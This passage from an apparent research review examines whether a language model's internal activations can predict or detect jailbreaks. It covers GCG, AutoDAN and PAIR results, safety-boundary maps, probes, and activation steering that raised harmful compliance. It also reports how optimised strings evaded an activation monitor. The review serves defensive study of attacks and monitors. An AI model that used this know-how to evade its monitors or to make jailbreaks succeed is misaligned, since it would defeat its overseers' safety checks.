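Here $e_n$ is the last layer's vector at the prompt's final token, $W$ is a fixed matrix, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. If two prompts have the same $e_n$, the model is equally likely to begin its reply to each with an apology. This need not hold for prompts with the same sentence-encoder embedding. A sentence encoder might barely separate an attack that asks for an agreeable opening from the control with a bare greeting, but $e_n$ must differ between them if the attack makes an immediate refusal less likely.

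This guarantee is strongest at the last layer, but it is least useful there because the model has almost finished computing its first token, so measuring is partly just observing the refusal. Measuring at an earlier layer is more of a prediction, but no single vector in that layer contains everything that will affect the reply.

The choice of layer also matters. *NeuroBreak* (2025) trained a probe on each layer of a model to recognise harmful prompts, and accuracy rose from 76% in the shallow layers to 93% in later ones. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one layer to predict whether an attack would succeed, then tested them on the others. Average accuracy was only 54% to 68%, depending on the model and the type of probe, compared with 50% for guessing. We may therefore learn little about layer 25 from a distance measured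 in layer 10.

Comparing distances across models is even harder. The vectors may not have the same length, since Llama 3.1 8B uses 4,096 numbers and Gemma 7B uses 3,072. Further safety training also changes a model's activations, so a developer who adds prompts to fill a gap can't assume that distances measured before and after that training are on the same scale.

Finally, outsiders can't measure activations in a closed model. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls defenders who see only a model's inputs and outputs "black-box".

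### Where successful attacks lie

Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, asked whether the target model's internal representations of successful attacks are more like those of harmless prompts. They recorded last-layer activations for 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts with similar formats and lengths, and used principal component analysis to reduce them to two dimensions. They measured how far attack prompts had moved along the line from the harmful average to the harmless average.

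The table gives their distances as percentages, with 0% at the harmful average and 100% at the harmless average. In PAIR, an attacking model repeatedly rewrites the request.

| Prompts | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 6% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| GCG, failed | 20% | 17% | 45% | 49% |
| GCG, succeeded | 50% | 53% | 48% | 52% |
| AutoDAN, failed | 17% | 35% | 41% | 23% |
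| AutoDAN, succeeded | 49% | 51% | 53% | 45% |
| PAIR, failed | 59% | 55% | 61% | 57% |
| PAIR, succeeded | 68% | 59% | 64% | 55% |

On the three Llama models, successful attempts always moved farther than failed attempts by the same method, although the gap was sometimes only three or four points. On Gemma, failed PAIR attempts moved farther than successful ones. Lin and colleagues attribute this to Gemma separating harmful and harmless prompts less clearly. The difference between harmful and harmless prompts accounted for at least 43% of the variation in Llama 2 7B's activations but only 8% in Gemma's.

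The comparison does not work across attack methods. On all four models, failed PAIR attempts were closer to the harmless average than successful GCG or AutoDAN attempts. One likely reason is that rewriting a prompt can make it harmless by removing the harmful request, and the team counted off-topic replies as failures.

There is some evidence that moving a prompt's activations towards the harmless side helps attacks succeed. When Lin and colleagues changed GCG's objective to push activations in that direction, its attack success rate on Llama 2 13B rose from 26% to 62%.

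Zhao and colleagues tracked jailbreaks through the layers of Llama 2 and two similar models, using 60 prompts of each type. In layers 6 and 8, the jailbreaks lay close to harmful prompts. They shifted slightly towards harmless prompts by layer 12 and much more by layers 28 and 32.

Zhao and colleagues then built a simple classifier for each layer, which compares a prompt's cosine distance to the average harmful prompt that the model had refused with its distance to the average harmless prompt. In the first twelve layers, these classifiers identified more than 80% of the jailbreaks that had got past the models, but they did worse in later layers. *NeuroBreak* found the opposite trend, perhaps because its probes were trained on disguised prompts like those in the test, while Zhao and colleagues used ordinary prompts from a chatbot's users. Later layers may hold more information about harm,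 but unfamiliar jailbreaks may also look least harmful there.

### What a larger sample changed

These 2024 pictures are based on small samples. *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) mapped the activations of Vicuna 7B using 32,507 prompts, including jailbreaks from seven attack methods. It also repeated the comparison by Zhao and colleagues in one late layer. With 60 prompts of each type, the jailbreaks lay close to harmless prompts, as before. With 500 of each, they lay apart from both harmless and harmful prompts.

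Gao and colleagues propose that the harmful prompts a model refuses occupy a closed region, whose edge they call the safety boundary. In their account, a jailbreak succeeds by leaving this region, though not necessarily toward harmless prompts. On their map, jailbreaks begin to leave in the lowest layers, which contradicts the idea of a gradual drift from harmful to harmless. For each attack method, fewer than 40% of the jailbreak activations were inside the harmful region.

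To test for a boundary, they moved the activations of refused prompts by a distance $r$ in a random direction. The model resisted more than 99% of these prompts when $r$ was 0. The rate fell as $r$ grew, most sharply over a narrow range, such as 10 to 20 in the first layer. This is consistent with a boundary, but a large random shift could also disrupt the model's processing in general. The sharpest drop came at larger distances in deeper layers, which they interpret as a wider safe region. A simpler explanation is that activation vectors usually get longer with depth, so a shift of the same size changes them proportionally less.

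The study also tested only one model, which had no dedicated safety training. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca and the jailbreaks from AdvBench, so some of the separation could reflect the source of the prompts, as happened with the probes that Wang and colleagues examined.

### What later work confirms

Some newer studies support the basic pattern in Lin and colleagues' results. *CodeMimicry* (2026) compared 50 successful attacks, 50 failed attacks and 50 harmless prompts, all written as code, on Llama 3 8B. From layer 16 onwards, the failed attacks formed an isolated group, while the successful ones lay near the harmless code. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, which accepts images as well as text. In the model's middle and deep layers, successful attacks shifted farther in a "jailbreak" direction than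 refused inputs, and harmless inputs hardly shifted.

But *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports almost the reverse. Its successful jailbreaks lay between harmful and harmless prompts in layer 5 and were inside the harmful region by layer 15, while some failed attempts stayed near the harmless prompts. *TERM* (2026) found no single region for jailbreaks in Llama 3.1 8B. Some attack methods formed clusters and others overlapped with harmless prompts, and this pattern changed with a different set of harmless prompts.

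The best-supported claim is only that, on several models, successful attacks lie farther from plainly harmful prompts than failed attempts by the same method. Studies do not agree on where the successful attacks end up or in which layer the move begins. Most of the evidence comes from two-dimensional plots of small samples, and *TERM* describes its own plots as qualitative.

### Close to harmless prompts, or far from the safety corpus?

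In Lin and colleagues' account, the informative measure is closeness to harmless text. The distance hypothesis instead concerns distance from the safety corpus, and the two measures can disagree. Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, with refused training prompts around (0, 0) and harmless prompts around (10, 0). Attack B, at (0, 8), is farther from the refused prompts than attack A, at (5, 0), but it is also farther from the harmless ones.

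B is farther from the refused prompts than A is, at 8 against 5, so it is the more dangerous attack under the distance hypothesis. But A is closer to the harmless prompts, at 5 against about 12.8, so A is more dangerous if success depends on looking harmless. The closed boundary that Gao and colleagues propose fits the distance hypothesis better, since B could succeed just by being outside the region of refused prompts.

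A researcher could test these accounts against each other with the nearest-neighbour distance $D_k$, by splitting the corpus into the harmful prompts $H$ and the harmless prompts $N$:

$$m(a) = D_k(a,H) - D_k(a,N)$$

Higher values mean the attack is relatively closer to harmless prompts. In the example, $m$ is 0 for A and about −4.8 for B. If $m$ predicted success better than $D_k(a,H)$ alone, that would support the explanation that attacks succeed because they look harmless. WildJailbreak would suit this test because it contains both kinds of prompt. The studies above compared attacks with convenient public prompts, and none measured distance to a safety corpus that the target was known to have been trained on.

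### Predicting success on unseen attacks

Kirch and colleagues tested most directly whether a model's activations can predict an attack's success. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, giving 10,800 attempts, and used a model judge to label each a success or a failure. They then trained probes to predict the label from the activations at the prompt's last token, averaged over all layers. They tried a linear probe and two nonlinear probes (a small transformer and a network with one hidden layer).

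When the test attempts came from the same methods as the training attempts, accuracy was above 80% on three models and at least 70% on the other two. The team then left each of the most successful methods out of training in turn. The table gives the average accuracy on the method left out.

| Model | Known methods | Unseen, linear | Unseen, transformer | Unseen, hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
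| Gemma 7B | at least 70% | 47% | 61% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | above 80% | 62% | 56% | 55% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | above 80% | 64% | 62% | 55% |
| Ministral 8B | above 80% | 79% | 76% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | at least 70% | 41% | 48% | 51% |

On four of the five models, the probes were not much better than guessing on unseen methods. They may have learned mainly to recognise methods that usually work, which is no help with a new method. On Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, the median method succeeded 4% of the time and the best one 40%, so knowing the method would help a lot in predicting the outcome.

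The accuracy figures for Ministral need some caution. The most successful attack method against it worked more than 90% of the time, and the test set seems to have included every attempt by the held-out method, without balancing successes and failures. If so, a probe that always predicted success would be right more than 90% of the time when the most successful method was held out. Accuracy may also understate what transfers, because a probe could rank a new method's prompts correctly but put the cut-off in the wrong place. The AUC would show whether this had happened.

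When Kirch and colleagues pushed activations in the direction that the hidden-layer probe associated with attack success, the models' average compliance with 100 plain harmful requests rose from 21% to 41%. Pushing the other way lowered it to about 5%. So a feature can influence refusal even if a new attack exploits a different one.

Zhao and colleagues' early-layer classifiers caught most jailbreaks without training on those attacks, which seems to contradict these results, but the classifiers had an easier task. They had to recognise that a prompt was harmful, while the probes of Kirch and colleagues had to predict which harmful prompts would work. A developer looking for gaps in a safety corpus needs to predict which harmful prompts will work.

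### Scoring a whole model

Activations can also provide a score for an entire model. *N-GLARE* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025; a different Lin) does this without generating any text. It runs four kinds of prepared conversation through the model: harmless chats (B), jailbreaks (J), plain harmful requests (P), and copies of the jailbreaks in which a fixed refusal replaces the assistant's replies (R).

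From the harmless chats, they find the main directions in which activations normally vary. At each step of a conversation, they then calculate the angle between the activations' movement and the direction that leads straight out of this normal range. A measure they call JSS shows how much the distribution of angles differs between two kinds of conversation. The model's score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\text{JSS}(J,B)}{\text{JSS}(P,B)} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\min_s \text{JSS}_s(J,R)}{\max_s \text{JSS}_s(J,R)}$$

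where $s$ is the stage of the conversation. The first half is high if jailbreaks stand out from harmless chats as clearly as plain harmful requests do. The second is high if jailbreaks remain about equally distinct from their refused copies throughout.

The team validated the score against rankings of more than 40 models from 21 red-teaming tests, in which testers attack a model and judge its replies. They report strong agreement at less than 1% of the cost, but they don't give a value in the text for Kendall's tau, the rank correlation they used. But for 33 of the models with individual scores in the appendix, tau between the activation score and the overall safety figure is only about 0.15, which could easily be chance. Llama 3 8B Instruct, for example, has one of the lowest activation scores and one of the highest safety figures.

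The method may be better suited to following one model through training. When the team trained a model to prefer harmful answers, JSS changed before the model's behaviour did in about 76% of runs. Helm and colleagues' method may be more practical for comparing different models, since it doesn't need activations.

Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, use distance to check whether a defence generalises. They study defences that retrain a model so that its activations on harmful material move far from where they used to be. Their mean minimum distance ratio compares this movement for altered and unaltered versions of the same material:

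$$\text{MMDR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{a \in A_i}\frac{d(h'_a,h_a)}{d(h'_i,h_i)}$$

Here $h$ and $h'$ are the activations before and after retraining, and $A_i$ contains the altered versions of harmful example $i$. If retraining moves the original's activations by 10, those of a version with random capitals by 9 and those of a French version by 6, the ratio for that example is 0.6. A value near 1 means the defence affects even the least affected version about as much as the original.

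The team calculated the ratio for 159 HarmBench behaviours, using random capitals and translations into five languages. The table compares this ratio with attack success rates on Llama 3 8B from the same paper. The GCG in the table is a stronger variant of the attack. In the vector attack, the attacker changes the model's input vectors directly. Two judges scored the same responses from this attack.

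| Defence | MMDR (Euclidean) | GCG variant | Vector attack, HarmBench judge | Vector attack, StrongREJECT judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 0.63 | 13.8% | 90.2% | 29.3% |
| RepBend | 0.70 | 11.3% | 73.2% | 39.0% |
| Triplet | 0.80 | 0% | 65.9% | 12.2% |
| Triplet with adversarial training | 0.80 | 3.8% | 75.6% | 4.9% |

Defences with a higher ratio tended to have lower attack success rates, but their ranking changes with the attack and the judge. Simko and colleagues do not report a correlation, and four defences are too few to establish one. None of these attacks uses capitals or translation, so the ratio has not been validated against the kinds of change it measures. It also does not directly measure distance from a safety corpus, because it compares a model with an earlier version of itself.

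### Are activations better than outside encoders?

The available comparisons mostly favour activations, but they compare them with outside classifiers rather than with distances between sentence embeddings. When Fomin left whole datasets out of training, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B's activations caught 59.5% of jailbreaks with a false-alarm rate of 3.7%. Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, caught 28.9% with a false-alarm rate of 3.0%. However, the Llama model caught 60.0% when asked to judge the prompts itself, without any training. Llama Guard was also much better than the probe on conversational harmful requests, catching 97.4% compared with 64.7%.

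*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) found a larger gap for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. An activation probe had an AUC of 0.993, compared with 0.709 for a ready-made text classifier. But when an attacker with access to the model optimised a string against the probe, the share of attacks the probe caught fell from 100% to 48%. The text classifier's share fell only from 62.5% to 60%, so it then caught more attacks than the probe.

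In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe on a middle layer blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 attacks produced by an adaptive method. It also separated two collections of harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.79, which can only reflect differences between the collections. A measurement inside the model can therefore still detect which dataset a prompt came from instead of whether it is harmful.

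Measuring both inside and outside the model may be better than choosing one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compared a linear probe with separate classifiers, one of them fine-tuned from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe almost matched the Haiku classifier. The separate classifiers' errors overlapped more with each other than with the probe's, and combining the probe with a small separate classifier gave the lowest attack success rate (ASR).

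None of these comparisons trains the same classifier on the same prompts, once with activations and once with sentence embeddings, and then tests both on an attack method left out of training. So it is hard to tell how much of the probes' advantage comes from the activations and how much from more suitable training data. Activations are probably the better choice for recognising disguised harm when the model's weights are available. The held-out results of Kirch and colleagues give little reason to expect activations to be better at predicting which unseen attacks will succeed.
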